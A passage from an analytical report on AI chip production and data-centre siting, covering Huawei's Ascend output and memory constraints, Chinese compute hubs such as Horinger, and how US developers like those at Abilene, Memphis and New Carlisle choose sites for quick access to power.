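Multiple patterning alone does not explain SMIC's low yields, because TSMC made its first 7 nm chips without EUV in 2018. SemiAnalysis blames an immature process, the export controls and the large size of Ascend dies. If defects fall randomly on a wafer, the yield is

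Y = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI assumes, for illustration, that 70% of the dies for one of Huawei's phone chips work. The formula then gives these yields for larger dies:

| Die | Area | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 phone chip | 137 mm² | 70% |
| One die of an Ascend 950 | about 400 mm² | 35% |
| One die of an Ascend 910C | about 665 mm² | 18% |
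| Die near the maximum size | 800 mm² | 12% |

Heffernan cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, that SMIC's 7 nm yield is 26%, compared with 90% at TSMC. The estimate is plausible for Ascend dies, but a yield figure is hard to interpret without the die size.

The table also suggests why Huawei chose smaller dies for the Ascend 950, its 2026 model. Each accelerator needs two dies, and a wafer would provide enough good ones for about 25 Ascend 950s but only seven 910Cs. A 950 does less arithmetic than a 910C at the precisions Epoch compares, but a wafer of 950s would still provide more than twice as much computing capacity as a wafer of 910Cs.

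SMIC can shrink its transistors somewhat further. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, and its next should fit about 137 million. The 3 nm process that TSMC uses for Nvidia's Rubin fits about 224 million. Epoch AI does not expect SMIC to get beyond the equivalent of 5 nm before the end of the decade.

### Ascend output and the shortage of memory

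Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2025 output at 800,000 Ascend chips and SemiAnalysis puts it at 805,000, up from 507,000 in 2024. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch bases part of its modelling on SemiAnalysis's figures for memory production.

Epoch's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million chips, the same number the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects. Epoch derives its estimate from the memory available for each model. The last column of the table below is the number of chips multiplied by 0.76 H100e for a 910C and about 0.5 for a 950.

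| Model | Units in 2026 | Source of memory | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM | 40,000 |

The total of 870,000 H100e is close to Epoch's 880,000. About two-fifths of this total depends on foreign memory. A teardown also found TSMC logic dies in a 910C, so China's supply chain is less separate than it appears from Huawei's sales. The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch infers them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two memory distributors and calls them highly speculative.

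Huawei's expected revenue gives a rough check on the total of 1.5 million chips. Tom's Hardware reported that the company expected $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, or $8,000 per chip. Epoch assumes a price of about $20,000 for a 950DT. The gap could mean that the other models are much cheaper, that Huawei keeps many chips for its own cloud, or that it makes fewer than 1.5 million.

Epoch assumes that Huawei accounts for 80% of the computing capacity produced by Chinese designers, which also include Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba. On that basis, Chinese designers will together produce about 1.1 million H100e in 2026, compared with 23 million from Nvidia.

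Logic chip production is probably not the main limit. At 25 accelerators per wafer, SMIC needs only about 3,500 wafers a month to make all the Ascend 950s in the table. Even at half as many per wafer, it would need 7,000 a month, much less than the 20,000 TSMC planned for its first Arizona fab.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is much scarcer. CXMT was processing about 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects this to reach 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. But Epoch expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026. If Huawei then relied on Chinese HBM alone, it would produce the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output. This estimate excludes accelerators with slower memory, which make up half of Huawei's units in 2026, so Huawei's share could be somewhat higher.

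By 2028, memory should explain less of the gap in computing capacity between Nvidia and Huawei. Epoch estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, and gets 2.7 times as much computing capacity from each gigabyte, which together make a gap of about 200 times. For 2028, it estimates 11 times as much memory and 9 times as much capacity per gigabyte, a gap of about 100 times. More memory would therefore help Huawei less in 2028 than it does now, unless its logic chips also improved.

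### East Data, West Computing

China has far more data-centre capacity than accelerators to fill it. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 1,000 Chinese facilities with over 24 GW of capacity, compared with 56 GW in the United States at the end of 2026. These figures cover all kinds of computing. At 1.5 kW each, including their share of server power, Huawei's 1.5 million accelerators would need about 2.3 GW, or a tenth of the Chinese total. This count is more detailed than most, but published estimates of Chinese capacity differ by a factor of 15.

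China's government started the "East Data, West Computing" programme in 2022 to move computing from crowded coastal cities to regions with cheap land and energy. Four of its eight hubs serve large urban areas nearby (Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei, the Yangtze delta, Guangdong, and Chengdu–Chongqing). The other four are in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou. Huawei and Tencent both have sites in Guizhou, according to Tom's Hardware's *China shifting massive AI data center complexes to rural provinces*.

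The hubs had more than 80% of China's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to the National Data Administration, cited in OKDIARIO's *Bajo tierra, en cuevas, y entrenando también inteligencia artificial*. Half the hubs are close to big cities, so this does not mean that 80% of the work has moved west.

Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, has the advantages of both kinds of hub. It has wind and solar power and a cold climate that reduces the cost of cooling, and it is only about 400 km from Beijing. A signal in optical fibre covers that distance and back in about 4 milliseconds. Local officials told El Español that over 80% of Horinger's computing capacity serves Beijing (*China 'coloniza' Mongolia con centros de datos y tecnología punta*, 2026).

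Horinger has 146,000 petaflops of AI capacity, according to official documents (a petaflop is a million billion operations per second). Chinese figures of this kind usually count 16-bit operations. If this one does, Horinger's capacity is about 148,000 H100e. Inner Mongolia as a whole had 363,000 petaflops in August 2026, almost four times as much as two years earlier. That is roughly 370,000 H100e, about a third of the capacity at Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

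Water could limit growth there. Inner Mongolia has about 2% of China's water resources. Data centres in Ulanqab, another city in the region, used only 0.33% of the city's water in 2025, but they are multiplying. According to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus*, the energy company Envision plans an 800 MW campus there by the end of 2027, and built the first 120 MW in less than a year at a fifth of the cost of comparable US projects. The campus's 420 MW of wind farms should average 35–40% of their capacity, enough to cover 60–70% of the 240 MW that the first two phases need.

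### The Horinger study

In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the power of Huawei's Horinger campus from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. Four buildings appeared complete, with enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power. Moving fans and water vapour showed that three of them were operating.

Satellite images can't show which chips are inside a data centre. Cottier and Bye inferred them from Huawei's sales, assuming that chips start working four months after sale. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

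Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's current IT power at 170 MW. This is less than 286 MW because one of the four buildings is not yet running and Epoch assumes that racks fill only about 76% of the space available for them. That rate is an average for all data centres in the Horinger area, so Huawei's own buildings may be fuller or emptier.

Other equipment at the site broadly supports the power estimate. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch's team also calculated 304 MW from the electrical substation and 230 MW from the backup generators. The type of chip is much less certain, because nobody has confirmed it from inside the buildings.

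| | Huawei Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 81,000 H100e | 1,112,000 H100e |
| IT power | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| IT power per 10,000 H100e | 21 MW | 8.5 MW |

The figures for the US site are from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). Horinger has about 7% as much computing capacity as the US site, or 13% at the top of Horinger's 90% interval. It needs about 2.5 times as much power for the same capacity. Cheap electricity can make up for this inefficiency, but it can't increase the number of chips.

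Huawei's next building at Horinger could need even more power per unit of capacity. Epoch expects it to open in early 2028 with Ascend 950DTs and to add 37,000 H100e and 135 MW, or 36 MW per 10,000 H100e. This measure doesn't fully reflect the 950DT's memory bandwidth, so the building should run models better than the ratio implies.

Horinger is probably not unusually small. Cottier and Bye searched China's main hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed it, though they could have missed others, especially in ordinary-looking buildings. One of the two, VNET's campus in Ulanqab, has about 123,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*.

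### List's infant industry

The German economist Friedrich List argued in *The National System of Political Economy* (1841) that new industries can't develop in competition with established foreign ones, so governments should protect them with tariffs until they have enough experience to compete. An export ban can also shield new industries from foreign competition, even though the foreign government that imposes it intends to hold them back.

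Huawei has considerable protection from competition with Nvidia. At Epoch's assumed prices of $40,000 for Nvidia's B300 and $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT, the B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the Ascend. China would need a tariff of about 240% on the B300 to make the Ascend competitive on that measure. The two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar, so Huawei would need no protection for some work.

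Those who think the controls have created a rival can cite Huawei's sales. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2026 that US export policy had "already largely backfired" by giving up the Chinese market. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but Huawei does have more orders than it can fill. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company has postponed sales abroad.

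Chinese AI companies are also helping to improve Huawei's software. DeepSeek failed to complete a training run for an earlier model on Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers. In April 2026 DeepSeek released a model it had optimised for them, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. Huawei also compensates for weak chips by using more of them. SemiAnalysis calculated in 2025 that a Huawei system with 384 Ascends had almost twice the computing capacity of Nvidia's 72-chip rack.

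The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, argues that Huawei is falling further behind. It finds that the best US chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's and projects that they will be 17 times as powerful by 2027. The comparison uses the specifications of single chips, so it leaves out Huawei's larger systems. But those systems use up scarce chips faster, so Huawei's limited chip output also suggests that it is falling further behind.

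Nvidia's past sales give an idea of how much capacity China has lost. In 2023, China and a few smaller restricted markets accounted for 20–25% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. The same share of Nvidia's 2026 output would be around 5 million H100e, more than four times what all Chinese designers will produce. Beijing's import limits caused some of this loss, and Nvidia might not have had enough chips to meet all demand.

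The controls have both helped and slowed China's chip industry, but so far they have slowed it far more. Bans on finished chips give Huawei customers, but bans on EUV machines and HBM stop it from making enough chips for them. Friedrich List's argument for protecting young industries depends on those industries being able to buy the machines they need to learn, and Huawei's suppliers can buy only some of them.

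Export controls are only partly responsible for China's new chip industry. China was already subsidising chipmakers before 2019, and Heffernan cites a Reuters report that regulators now require new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Beijing would probably keep protecting Huawei even if the United States lifted its ban on finished chips.

China could become a much larger producer by 2030 if its memory makers expand quickly. In an optimistic scenario from Epoch AI, they process 2 million DRAM wafers a month by then and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then produce 12–18 million H100e in 2030. This would be more than half of Nvidia's output in 2026, but at most 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

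## The United States: data centres move from network hubs to available power

Data centres in the United States first clustered where internet networks met, especially in Northern Virginia. Three of the largest AI sites of 2026 are in places without that history: Abilene in Texas, Memphis in Tennessee and New Carlisle in Indiana. Their developers use different chips and sources of electricity, but each found hundreds of megawatts within about two years. Getting power early is worth far more to them than getting it cheaply, because a large campus loses so much money while its chips sit idle.

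### Northern Virginia's fibre exchanges

In 1992, several network operators began exchanging traffic at MAE-East in Tysons Corner, near Washington, one of the first places where commercial internet networks connected to one another. Later in the decade, Equinix opened an exchange building further west, in Ashburn, Loudoun County. A network with equipment in such a building can reach any other network there over a short cable instead of leasing a fibre line to each one. Every new network makes the exchange more useful to the others and gives carriers another reason to lay fibre to it.

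Earlier data centres also drew later ones. Amazon opened its first cloud region in Northern Virginia in 2006. A region consists of several groups of data centres that store copies of the same data, and Amazon places the groups within 100 km of one another so that the copies stay synchronised. When customers in the region need more capacity, Amazon has to add it nearby. Electricians, equipment suppliers and trained technicians followed the data centres, much as Marshall described for industrial towns.

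Tax rules also helped. Since 2010, Virginia has let operators buy servers free of sales tax if they invest at least $150 million and create enough jobs. At Northern Virginia's 6% rate, this saves $60 million on every billion dollars of equipment. Loudoun County separately taxes the equipment every year, and data centres provided roughly a third of its revenue in 2023. This revenue gave local officials a strong reason to approve more data centres.

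In July 2022 the local utility, Dominion Energy, told developers that it lacked the transmission lines to connect new data centres in eastern Loudoun. By 2024 it was warning that sites above 100 MW might wait up to seven years for a connection.

### Abilene, Texas

The developer Crusoe built the Abilene campus, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them as part of its Stargate programme. Workers began clearing the land on 31 May 2024, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. The first of eight similar buildings was running by late September 2025, with about 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs and 103 MW of IT power. Oracle told investors on 10 September 2026 that it had delivered six buildings with 618 MW. Epoch AI estimates that the last two opened around 1 November, though Oracle has not confirmed that date. Their opening would bring the campus to 824 MW and 1.02 million H100 equivalents,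 at a cost of $31.2 billion.

A 200 MW substation had stood on the site since 2022, two years before the land clearing. After an expansion in 2024, it could supply the first two buildings. The other buildings probably depended on a second, 1 GW substation, which looked nearly complete in January 2026.

The role of gas at Abilene is less clear. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, notes a January 2025 application for a 360.5 MW backup gas plant on the site. Epoch AI describes on-site gas as part of the regular supply, alongside grid power that includes local wind. The plant may have started as backup, then run regularly while the campus waited for its larger grid connection.

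The fast schedule may have made the campus less reliable. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* cites a report that faults in power and cooling equipment took the campus offline for days at a time in its first winter. In March 2026, OpenAI cancelled a plan to expand the site to 2.1 GW, and Microsoft later took the adjacent 900 MW.

### Memphis, Tennessee

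Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, chose a disused Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis for Colossus 1. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start of work to 24 April 2024, and by 2 September the building had 100,000 H100s and 139 MW of IT power. Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10* gives the installation time as 122 days. The site now has 340 MW and around 230,000 GPUs, a mix of H100s, H200s and B200s. Anthropic has rented all of it since about June 2026.

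The grid did not supply that much power so quickly. The site had 278 MW of IT power in February 2025, but a utility document from May shows that it was receiving only 150 MW from the grid, with another 150 MW on request. Gas turbines made up the difference. According to Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, xAI had a permit for 15 turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 at the peak.

For Colossus 2, xAI bought a warehouse elsewhere in Memphis in March 2025. After residents objected to turbines in the city, the company put the turbines for Colossus 2 across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi, on the site of a former Duke Energy power plant. SemiAnalysis reports that Mississippi regulators soon gave it temporary approval to run them. Power lines carry the electricity to the data centre in Tennessee.

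The first cluster at Colossus 2, with about 110,000 GB200 processors and 239 MW of IT power, was running by 19 October 2025. In late November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the site had 1,246 MW of power, up from its August estimate of 946 MW, and computing capacity equivalent to 1.48 million H100 processors. It is the largest AI data centre Epoch AI knows of.

### New Carlisle, Indiana

Amazon built its New Carlisle campus on 1,200 acres (about 5 square kilometres) of farmland. The campus runs on grid power from Indiana Michigan Power, has backup generators and uses outside air for cooling. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* dates the first land clearing to February 2024. Seven buildings with 398 MW were probably running by June 2025, and in October 2025 Amazon's cloud chief said that about 500,000 of the company's Trainium2 chips were operating there. By October 2026, the campus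 had an estimated 1,037 MW and 818,000 H100e across 18 buildings.

Reported construction times depend on when the count begins. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reports that construction began in September 2024 and that seven buildings were running seven months later. Sixteen months passed between the first land clearing and Epoch's date for those buildings.

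| Site | Main chips | Power source | First large block, after land clearing or start of work | Latest IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | Nvidia B200, B300 | Grid and on-site gas | 103 MW after 16 months | 824 MW, November 2026 |
| Colossus 1 | Nvidia H100, H200, B200 | Grid and gas turbines | 139 MW after 4 months | 340 MW, June 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200, B300 | Gas turbines in Mississippi | 239 MW after 8 months | 1,246 MW, November 2026 |
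| New Carlisle | Amazon Trainium2 | Grid | 398 MW after 16 months | 1,037 MW, October 2026 |

These are estimates by Epoch AI, which warns in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* that about one in five of the ranking's IT power figures is off by more than a factor of 1.4.

Colossus 2 took under 16 months to reach 946 MW, while New Carlisle took 25 months to reach 910 MW and Abilene took 29 months to reach 824 MW. xAI was faster partly because it used turbines in Mississippi and partly because it moved into an existing warehouse, whereas the other two companies had to put up buildings first. Grid power is not always slow, since New Carlisle had almost four times as much capacity running after 16 months as Abilene did.

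### A model of the developer's choice

Economists often describe this kind of decision with a discrete-choice model, in which someone picks one option from a fixed list. Here the options are US counties. The developer gives each county j a value:

V_j = w₁ × power + w₂ × fibre + w₃ × land + w₄ × tax + w₅ × climate + w₆ × nearby users

Each factor is a score for the county, and each w is the weight that the developer gives it. The developer picks the county with the highest value. Researchers can't see everything that influences a developer, so they add a random term to each value. In the standard version, which the US economist Daniel McFadden published in 1974, the probability of choosing county j is then

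P_j = e^(V_j) / Σ_k e^(V_k)

where the sum covers all the counties on the list. Researchers look at where companies actually built and calculate which weights make those choices most likely.

The example below compares Loudoun County with the Abilene area. The scores, out of ten, and the weights are invented for illustration.

| Factor | Loudoun | Abilene | Weight, cloud region | Weight, AI training |
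|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power available soon | 2 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Fibre | 10 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Land | 2 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Tax | 8 | 8 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Climate | 6 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Nearby users | 10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

With the cloud weights, Loudoun has a value of 7.2 and Abilene 5.35, so the developer picks Loudoun with a probability of 86%. Switching to the training weights, with the counties unchanged, gives Loudoun 4.0 and Abilene 7.3, so the developer picks Abilene with a probability of 96%.

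Tax makes no difference here because the two tax scores are equal. This is close to reality, since more than 30 states now exempt data centre equipment from sales tax. A state without an exemption may lose projects, but adopting one gives it little advantage over states that already have one.

The model handles similar counties badly. Suppose a developer is equally likely to pick Loudoun or Abilene, and then a second county just like Abilene joins the list. The formula gives each of the three a probability of one third. In reality, a developer who prefers West Texas would choose between the two counties there, and Loudoun's probability would stay at one half.

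### Third-party and cloud data centres before the AI boom

*Where the Cloud Rests* (Pan Fang and Greenstein, 2025) compares where two kinds of company opened US data centres in 2018 and 2019. Third-party companies rent space to many customers, while cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft build for their own services. The paper models how a county's population density, mix of industries and costs predicted new openings.

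Third-party data centre companies preferred cities, even though land and operations cost more there. Their customers include hospitals, banks and traders, some of whom lose money or face risks if data arrives a few milliseconds late. Every metropolitan area with more than 700,000 people had at least one third-party data centre, while many mid-sized cities had none, according to Rice Business' *Data center location decisions focus on cost and proximity, not job centers*. Cloud providers responded more strongly to the cost of land, construction and power, and put very large sites in a few less populated places. *Where the Cloud Rests* contains little evidence that they would spread beyond a small number of such places.

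The study shows that companies were moving data centres away from users before the AI boom, but its data is too old to show how much they will now give up to get power sooner. In 2019, cloud providers could choose a site for its low costs because a power connection was usually available. The study's prediction that data centres would concentrate in a few locations has proved only partly right. Abilene, Memphis and New Carlisle were not established hubs, but new clusters are forming around them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* describes a second campus, planned for 1,400 MW, 20 km from the first one in Abilene.

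### What a month of delay costs

A campus with 1.1 GW of facility power costs about $35 billion. In March 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon's New Carlisle campus had 910 MW of IT power and a cost of $34.5 billion. Epoch adds 20% for cooling and losses at Amazon's sites, which brings New Carlisle's facility power to 1.09 GW. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical cost of around $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, or $33 billion for a 1.1 GW campus.

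If the owner writes off $35 billion over five years, one idle month costs

$35 billion / 60 = $583 million

At full power, the campus uses 1.1 million kW × 8,760 hours, or 9.6 billion kWh, a year. A price cut of one cent per kWh therefore saves $96 million a year. One idle month costs the owner about $580 million, as much as about six years of that saving or a full year's electricity at 6 cents per kWh.

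Two of the assumptions pull in opposite directions:

- **Use of power.** Data centres typically draw 60–80% of their capacity on average, according to Epoch AI. At 70%, the cheaper electricity saves only $67 million a year, and it takes almost nine years to make up for the month.
- **Lifetime.** Chips lose value quickly, but buildings and substations can last for decades. Epoch attributes about two-thirds of the cost to computing hardware. If the owner writes off the rest over 20 years, an idle month costs about $440 million, or four and a half years of the saving.

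The example also assumes the owner has already paid for everything. A developer who expects a late connection can order the chips later, and then loses mainly the revenue or research those chips would have made possible. That loss may still be larger than the write-off, since AI companies were short of computing capacity throughout 2026.

Computing hardware for this campus costs about $24 billion, so a 6% sales tax would add $1.4 billion, as much as leaving the campus idle for two and a half months would cost. A developer would therefore do better to choose a site with the tax over one without it if the taxed site could supply power three months earlier. **Time to power**, the wait at a site before enough electricity is available, matters more than the price of electricity or most tax breaks.

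### Which AI work can be far from its users

During training, chips constantly exchange data, so they need very fast links between them. Training involves almost no contact with users, so a company can train a model in West Texas or Indiana without anyone noticing the distance. Some work can also run across several sites. Albergotti (2025) reports in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* that Project Rainier, the Amazon system that includes New Carlisle, has a million Trainium2 chips in three states. Anthropic can also divide separate jobs between the sites, so this does not prove that a single training run used all the chips at once.

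Replies to users have to travel. Shao, Yu and Wong (2025), in *Stochastic Long-Term Joint Decarbonization Planning for Power Systems and Data Centers*, assume a network delay of 0.82 ms per 100 miles (160 km). If a service can accept a one-way delay of T milliseconds, its data centre can be up to

100 × T / 0.82 miles

from the user. A limit of 10 ms allows about 1,200 miles, and a limit of 1 ms only about 120. Abilene is roughly 1,500 miles from New York, so a question and its answer spend about 25 ms on the way. A chatbot usually needs seconds to write its answer, and nobody would notice the difference.

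Distance matters more when an AI system queries a database many times before replying. If the database is in Virginia and the model is 1,500 miles away, 50 requests in a row add more than a second of delay. Companies that keep their data in Northern Virginia therefore have a reason to run models there too. High-speed trading and some hospital systems also need nearby computers. Most of the work at Abilene, Memphis and New Carlisle probably has no such requirement.

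### Grid queues and on-site gas

*AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026) reports that 23.1 GW of data centre capacity was under construction worldwide at the end of September 2025, including 15.9 GW in the United States. US utilities had seen little growth in demand for about 15 years, and new transmission lines can take a decade. Developers now queue for grid connections, and often apply in several places to see which connection comes first.

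Queue totals are therefore a poor guide to future demand. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, had 474 GW of large projects in its queue in late 2026 (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). That is more than five times the grid's record demand and 23 times the total facility power of the 99 large AI data centres that Epoch AI covers. The chairman of the state's utility commission said in June that much of the load would never come. A 2025 state law, Senate Bill 6, is meant to discourage speculative applications. Applicants must pay for most of the grid upgrades, disclose duplicate requests in Texas, accept being cut off in an emergency and prove that they control a site.

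Many developers avoid the wait by generating their own power. At least three of the seven US Stargate sites will have their own gas plants, which should save time but raise costs, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. The example above shows why developers accept the higher costs. If on-site gas costs 3 cents per kWh more than grid power, a 1.1 GW campus pays $290 million more a year. Opening six months earlier is worth $3.5 billion, enough to cover the extra cost of gas for 12 years.

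On-site gas power also has drawbacks. Turbine makers have long order books, the site needs a pipeline, and people nearby breathe the exhaust. A campus without a grid connection also needs spare turbines, because it can't draw power from the grid while others are being repaired.

Northern Virginia's data centres could still expand if utilities built enough power plants and transmission lines. Shao and colleagues modelled 15 years of joint planning of power plants, transmission lines and data centres in PJM, the grid region that stretches from New Jersey to Illinois. They found that PJM could support up to 55 GW of data centre demand, with Virginia and northern Illinois as the best locations. Their model minimises total costs and emissions for the whole region, whereas a developer mainly wants to know which site will have power next year.

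### Whether power plants follow data centres

*Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (Ma, 2026) examines whether data centres lead utilities and power companies to build new plants nearby. If they did, local power shortages would correct themselves after a few years. The study compares the floor area of data centres with the generating capacity that came into service in each of 3,005 US counties, for each year from 2010 to 2024.

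Ma used double machine learning. One statistical model predicted a county's new power generation from its income, population density, economic output and other controls, and another predicted its data centre area from the same information. Ma then compared the two models' prediction errors to test whether counties with more data centre area than predicted also added more generation than predicted.

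Places with more data-centre floor area did add more generation. Each increase of about 2.7-fold in floor area (one unit on the natural log scale) was associated with 3.04 MW more new generation (95% interval 1.56 to 4.52). When Ma trimmed the most extreme values to reduce the influence of places like Loudoun, the estimate fell to 1.98 MW (1.25 to 2.72). Even on the higher estimate, a tenfold increase in floor area is associated with only 7 MW, while one building at Abilene needs 103 MW.

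Ma interprets the results as causal, partly because of a second analysis that follows counties from the year they get their first data centre. New generation seems to jump in the third year, which is about how long a power plant takes to build. But the estimate for that year is 1,620 MW, with an interval from −282 to 3,522 MW that includes zero. The estimate is also implausibly large, since the average county added 9 MW a year and the most any county added in a single year was 3,185 MW.

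Another reason for caution is that a developer may choose a county because it knows a power plant is coming, and Ma accepts that the study can't fully exclude this. Electricity also crosses county borders, so a new plant that serves a data centre may be in another county or state. The study finds a clear positive effect in the West, a negative one in the Northeast, and no clear effect in the Midwest or in the South, which includes Virginia and Texas. The data ends in 2024, when only one of the four sites in the table, Colossus 1, was operating.

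The study shows that data centres and power plants have tended to grow in the same counties, at least in the West, but it gives developers little reason to expect new plants to be built in time.

### Local opposition and the Texas pause

Residents object to data centres because of noise, water use, turbine exhaust and higher electricity bills, and the promise of jobs doesn't always change their minds. Oracle representatives have promised 1,000 long-term jobs at Abilene, but Kern, citing the Texas Tribune, puts the number of people needed to run the campus at about 100. The project should bring the city about $30 million a year after tax reductions, and Abilene's sales tax revenue was 34% higher in the first months of 2026 than a year earlier. Rents in the city have risen by nearly 50%.

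Opposition now affects where companies can build. In July 2026, New York State banned new data centres above 50 MW for a year. In Northern Virginia, Amazon dropped plans for four data centres after a local backlash and offered the land for housing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Texas has suspended 17 data center construction permits* (2026). A year's delay costs a developer far more than most states can offer in tax breaks, so even a temporary ban can lead a developer to build elsewhere.

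Texas has 15 of the large AI sites that Epoch AI covers, more than any other state and about twice as many as Virginia. Epoch mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, so it misses much of Virginia's older capacity. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT and the utility commission to audit all data centres waiting for a grid connection before any more could go ahead (Cobler 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). ERCOT had already planned to audit several projects, but the order changed its timetable and added requirements.

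The order affected about 300 large projects and left out many others, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports 1,800, which may include smaller projects or several requests for the same project.

In September, Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres until the audit was complete. This largely blocked data centres from building gas plants on site, because those plants need air permits. The regulator's automatic system still kept approving storm-water permits for construction. The regulator later suspended 17 of these permits and shut the system down.

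The regulator resumed normal reviews on 16 November. The first permit after that apparently went to SpaceX, for a $24 billion data centre at Starbase on the Gulf coast. Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that ERCOT had completed its audit, but Kern writes that it had only finished gathering information. Kern's version fits the timetable better, because 93% of companies had answered ERCOT's questions on 5 November and ERCOT's reports are not due until 10 December. The utility commission plans to discuss the reports a week later.

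As of late November 2026, companies can obtain environmental permits again, but those that need a new grid connection are probably still waiting for the audit. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in the November election, takes office on 19 January 2027 and has promised an immediate moratorium until lawmakers pass stricter rules. Developers with their own gas plants could continue if the moratorium covers only grid connections, but many of them would have to look for power in another state if it also covers air permits.

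## The Gulf and Southeast Asia: data centres placed by capital, energy and export licences

Abu Dhabi and Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, both host computing for customers in other countries. Abu Dhabi has state money and can add power plants quickly, but until July 2026 it needed US licences for its AI chips. Johor grew first. It had cheap land and spare electricity, and most buyers there didn't need a licence. A model that minimises costs also favours the Gulf, but it leaves out the risk of attacks like those that damaged three data centres there in March 2026.

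### Abu Dhabi's 5 GW campus

The UAE-US AI Campus is a plan for up to 5 GW of data centres near Abu Dhabi, and Stargate UAE is its first gigawatt. G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project, and its subsidiary Khazna is developing the site. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports that Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate Stargate UAE, and Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are partners.

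| Part of the campus | Capacity | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First block of Stargate UAE | 200 MW | Due by the end of 2026, no confirmed operating capacity |
| Rest of Stargate UAE | 800 MW | Part of the first phase, which is going ahead |
| Later phases | 4 GW | Planned, probably at several sites |

In February, a contractor said that the buildings for the first 200 MW of Stargate were standing, according to Zawya's *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate*. In June, officials promised 500 MW by the end of the year (Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026)). That figure may include other buildings on the campus, because later reports still give 200 MW for Stargate. In late October, The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) reported that it was unclear how far the first phase had progressed.

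Reuters puts the cost of Stargate UAE's first gigawatt at $30 billion. *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) reports that the country's AI minister used a similar figure for the whole campus. The figure fits one gigawatt much better, given what large AI data centres typically cost.

The UAE used about 173 TWh of electricity in 2025, and its data centres used only 3 TWh of that. At full load, Stargate UAE would use almost 9 TWh a year and the whole campus about 44 TWh, a quarter of the country's current consumption. The campus therefore needs new power plants. State-backed companies are building two large ones:

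- A $6.1 billion project combines 5.2 GW of solar panels with 19 GWh of batteries to supply 1 GW day and night from 2027.
- A 1 GW gas plant at Al Dhafra, financed at $980 million, is specifically for data centres.

The solar project costs about a fifth as much as a 1 GW AI data centre, and the gas plant about 3%, so paying for power is a small problem for an investor who can afford the chips. The National argues that the UAE's main advantage is that state-backed bodies plan the power plants, transmission lines and much of the demand together. Under this system, however, companies can't sign their own contracts with solar or wind farms, which makes it harder for US cloud providers to meet their clean-energy targets.

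### The licences for Abu Dhabi's chips

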